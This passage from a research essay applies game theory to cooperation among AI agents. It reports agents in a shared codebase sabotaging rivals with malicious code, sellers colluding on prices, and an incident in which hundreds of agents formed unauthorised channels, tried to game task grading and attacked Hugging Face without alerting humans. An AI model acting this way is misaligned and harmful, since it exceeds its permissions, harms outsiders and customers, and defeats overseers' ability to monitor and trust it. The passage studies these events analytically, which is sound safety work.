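### Does conditional response rescue the claim?

Someone who thinks repetition is necessary could reply that most of these routes reproduce the conditional response that repetition provides, in which an agent cooperates because the treatment it receives depends on what it does. The algebra of the donation game gives this reply some support, since very different routes to cooperation require some quantity to exceed the same ratio, c/b.

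| Route to cooperation | What must exceed c/b |
|---|---|
| Grim trigger in a repeated game | δ |
| Reputation among strangers | δ × the chance that a partner sees the record |
| A program that simulates its opponent and copies it | The chance that it simulates instead of cooperating blindly |
| Recursive simulation | The chance of another simulation |
| Reasoning from similarity | The chance that a similar agent would switch too |

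However, conditional response is a much weaker requirement than repetition. Cooperating in the donation game always costs c, so a self-interested agent will do it only if it expects something in return. Saying that the agent needs some link between its choice and its payoff almost restates that it is self-interested. The original claim was that this link has to come from meeting again, but CliqueBot, mediators and contracts create it without repeated interaction.

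Reasoning from similarity doesn't fit even the weaker claim because, as Kovarik and colleagues point out, the partner doesn't observe or respond to anything. Causal decision theorists would call cooperating on this basis a mistake, but several language models already do it while trying to maximise their own payoff.

The reply is stronger when applied to institutions. A mediator has to follow its published plan, and someone has to enforce a contract. They often do so because they want future business, so repetition still matters, but between the agents and the institution rather than between the agents. Two agents that will never meet again could cooperate because both use a payment service that expects future business. Code that holds the agents' deposits and pays them out automatically could remove the need for even this repetition, if both agents can verify that it will run as written.

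## Agents in shared software systems and markets

In most of the games so far, agents chose from a short list of moves. Agents working in real software can also edit one another's work, lock each other out or leave messages in places not meant for them. Two bodies of evidence from the summer of 2026 show what agents did with this wider range of actions. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, put copies of its models to work in shared codebases and markets. At OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work alone found one another, collaborated for days and broke into another company's systems.

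### Three jobs on one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three instances of the same Claude model each had to convert the same Python program into a different programming language. All three could change the program, but none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

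With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out, and some ended when all but one gave up.

An example shows why this is a social dilemma. Suppose each of three agents values having its own language adopted at 3 and any other outcome at 0, and loses 0.5 by fighting. If all three fight on equal terms, each can expect 0.5. If they hold a fair contest instead, each can expect 1. But an agent that fights while the other two play fair wins outright and gets 2.5, and an agent that plays fair while the others fight gets nothing. Agreeing to a fair contest is cooperation, and fighting is defection.

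Mythos 5 agents ended 98 percent of their episodes with a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many successful episodes, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised in written notes, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. But more capable models weren't always more peaceful, and in some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce.

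In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then let the Rust agent have the codebase and gave up their own instructions. This is hard to explain by self-interest, because in the example above a loser could expect at least 0.5 from going back to fighting and 0 from conceding. The losers may have thought more fighting was hopeless, or they may have been inclined to keep an agreement.

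### Sellers in one market

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell goods in the same market. All paid the same wholesale price, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. They played a Bertrand game, in which customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition in a single round pushes the price down to roughly the wholesale price.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. The learning programs in the earlier pricing experiments took tens of thousands of rounds or more to reach high prices.

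The theory of repeated games shows when such an agreement can last. Suppose n sellers split a total profit of 1 per round at the high price. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny takes almost all of that profit once. If the others respond with a permanent price war, it earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is better when

1/(n(1 − δ)) > 1, which simplifies to δ > 1 − 1/n.

The discount factor, δ, must therefore be above 2/3 with three sellers and above 7/8 with eight. If δ is simply the chance of another round, the average number of rounds must be greater than the number of sellers.

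Anthropic doesn't report whether the sellers knew which round would be the last, or how they would have responded if one of them had cut its price. The threat of a price war could have kept them colluding, or they could have been inclined to make agreements largely regardless of future profits.

Copies of a model don't always manage to cooperate. When agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could talk, they all settled on the same strategy, defected at the same time and did badly. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it by checking up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A seller can see at once whether its rivals are keeping their prices high, but an agent that waits its turn in a flooded queue can't be sure the others are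 waiting too, and it may never get a turn.

### The July 2026 incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

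On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages in a system other agents used, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

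In *the hugging face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she found completely separate agents forming large teams, when she had expected a few agents or several helpers launched by one. Most shared the goal of finding a general way to get their tasks marked as passed even when they couldn't solve them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn more about how OpenAI marked the tasks.

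The agents divided up this work. The agent that had started the message board was running low on budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and much more budget left. The newcomer became a leading coordinator and sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

They also developed rules for sharing files and equipment. An agent could claim ownership of something, post HOLD to ask others to wait, or post VETO to block a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace it. It announced a countdown, waited for objections and uploaded the copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules didn't always work well. Another agent gave the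 others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. Signatures could support a reputation system because they make an identity harder to fake, but the agents seem to have used them mainly to establish whose instructions to trust.

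Some agents even ran experiments that could ruin their own chances. One volunteered for a test that might crash its system and was not heard from again, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it. Another, which still had a very large budget, worried about losing its chance of passing but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. It reasoned that its prospects might already be "near zero". A third promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It apparently gave in after a peer pressed it to keep its word because the results could save hundreds of others.

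Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the transcripts. They warn that these analysis agents made mistakes and may have described the behaviour too charitably. The counts and motives reported here are therefore less certain than the fact that the agents in the transcripts worked together.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), all this effort did nothing to improve the agents' scores, because they had misunderstood how OpenAI graded the tasks. The sacrifices did help the group's projects along, but they are evidence only that agents were willing to give something up for others, which is half of cooperation as defined here.

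### Why agents sacrificed their own tasks

Many of these sacrifices may have been cheap. Suppose an agent has a chance p of passing its task and could give that up for an experiment that raises the chance of passing for each of N others by g. If it gives each peer's success a weight w, compared with 1 for its own, it should volunteer when

wNg > p.

With N = 500 and g = 0.001, an agent with a 1 percent chance of passing will volunteer if w is above 0.02. An agent with a 50 percent chance will volunteer only if w is above 1, which means it values a peer's success more than its own.

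OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and some volunteers believed they had already seen something that would disqualify them. An agent that had proposed one of the experiments set up its own version but deleted it minutes before finishing its task. It had estimated the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20 percent and saw little benefit to the other agents.

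But having little to lose can't fully explain why the agent volunteered. If it cared only about its own task, its w would be 0 and it would gain nothing by volunteering, however hopeless the task was, so something else must have given it a reason to help.

Reciprocity seems to explain only a little of this cooperation. One agent offered to watch over another's task if the other did the same, and OpenAI also describes agents offering their expertise in exchange for help. However, Wijk and colleagues found that explicit trades made up a very small part of the activity, and an agent that ends its own run can't be repaid. The timing also fits poorly. In a repeated game, cooperation should fall as the last round approaches, but agents close to the end of their budgets were the most likely to volunteer and often made an effort to pass on what they knew.

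Ordinary sharing is harder to judge. An agent that posted a useful tool early on might reasonably have hoped for help later, but it is unclear how many agents expected this. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, although agents could easily have used what others found while working only on their own tasks. They also had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in how the tasks were marked, and only 21 as wanting to help peers, strengthen the group or reciprocate. The second label doesn't distinguish altruism from reciprocity, but the results suggest that most agents joined for something they also wanted themselves.

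OpenAI thinks the collaboration began with training. It trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels, and training reinforced the behaviour. Serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one training run. The research model behind most of the July activity had also trained while an earlier unofficial message board existed.

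This would explain why agents were so quick to join the board and take on roles. It explains sacrifice less directly, because communicating with a peer is different from giving up one's own task for it. If OpenAI had also rewarded agents for their team's results, sacrifice could have increased an agent's reward during training. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that public information shows only that agents were trained to work under a coordinator. He also points to a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across runs without permission. Either both companies' training produces this behavior, or agents can acquire it in some other way.

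Most of the agents ran on the same model, but the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote gives little evidence that they expected copies to choose as they did. In it, agents refer to peers, fairness and the good of the collective, and the agent that deleted its own experiment weighed its private risk. Anthropic's experiments also show that identical agents can sabotage one another or all defect together. Similarity may have helped the agents communicate. They often understood very short messages at once, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this could be because they were similar models working on similar tasks.

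Finally, some agents may just have been following instructions. The agent that tried to delay its experiment had earlier reasoned, "We should obey collective." OpenAI describes another agent that paused because its plan would harm real infrastructure, then carried on as if it had permission after a peer posted GO with a six-minute deadline. In the sample of 100, the model listed direct assignment or division of labour among the motives of 25. But compliance doesn't explain why some agents proposed risky experiments themselves and described them as altruistic, or why others refused to take part in the attack.

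The most plausible account combines several of these explanations: training made agents willing to work with others, those with hopeless tasks had little to lose by making a sacrifice, and requests from peers prompted specific actions. A controlled experiment could test this by varying an agent's chance of passing, the benefit to its peers and whether a peer orders the sacrifice or only mentions it. The order should matter more than the benefit if agents are mainly obeying, but the benefit should matter even without an order if they care about the group.

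### Compatible goals and the four conditions

All four conditions hold at least loosely in each of the three main cases.

| | Codebase | Market | July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated interaction | Up to four hours | Repeated rounds | Several days, with many partners |
| Shared resource | One program | The same customers | Message board, files and tools |
| Long-lived goals | Lasted for the episode | Lasted for the game | Lasted for the task, and sometimes passed to a successor |
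| Uncertainty | Who else was there and what they wanted | What rivals would charge next | How OpenAI marked the tasks |
| Could all the agents reach their goals? | No | Yes, at customers' expense | Yes, as far as they knew |
| Result | Sabotage, with many truces | High prices | Shared work and some sacrifice |

The cases differ most clearly in whether one agent's success ruled out another's. Only one language could prevail in the codebase, but a high price could benefit every seller, and a method for passing impossible tasks would have worked for many agents at once. Sharing also had different effects, since an agent changing the codebase could destroy a rival's work, while hundreds of agents could read the same message without using it up.

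Anthropic's other experiments support this interpretation. The company asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a computer game together. Groups of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 made many conflicting changes and then abandoned them, so little of their work reached the finished program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its changes accepted. The Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 groups coordinated badly, but Anthropic describes no sabotage among them, even though these models were the most aggressive when their jobs conflicted.

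In another experiment, 45 agents with identical instructions shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They built tools, specialised, and found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million, but Anthropic considers the two approaches about equally efficient in the parts of the code that both searched. A common job can lead agents to divide the work even when this gives them little advantage.

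The comparison between the codebase and the July incident is much less controlled. The models came from different companies and had different training, and the OpenAI agents had a message board, while the three rival agents in the codebase had to discover one another. To isolate the effect of goals, Anthropic could rerun the codebase experiment with the same target language for all three agents.

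Compatible goals aren't sufficient for cooperation either. Agents in the job queue could all have got more work done by holding back, but they still flooded it. Agents with incompatible goals can still reach a truce, as they did in nearly all the Mythos 5 episodes, by finding an outcome they can all accept, such as leaving the decision to a human. Repetition gave those agents time to find one, but the time only helped once they understood what the others wanted.

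### Cooperation that harmed outsiders

The sellers' agreement would have cost their customers money, and the OpenAI agents obtained some of Hugging Face's private data. Many of these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. The agents' concern rarely extended beyond the group, which suggests that a general concern for others does not explain their sacrifices.

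Some agents, however, saw what the group was doing and left. Another agent asked whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access. A peer vetoed this as manipulation, and the agent obeyed. Members could therefore use the group's rules to protect an outsider, although the same rules also helped the group organise the attack.

OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Anderson warns that making agents more resistant to one another could have drawbacks. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied to rivals, threatened them and formed cartels in a simulated business competition called Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this behaviour partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks, and it disappeared in Opus 4.8, which had neither kind of training. Agents that held firmly to their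 own instructions would have been harder to recruit in July, but the agents fighting over the codebase could reach a truce only if they were willing to set their instructions aside.
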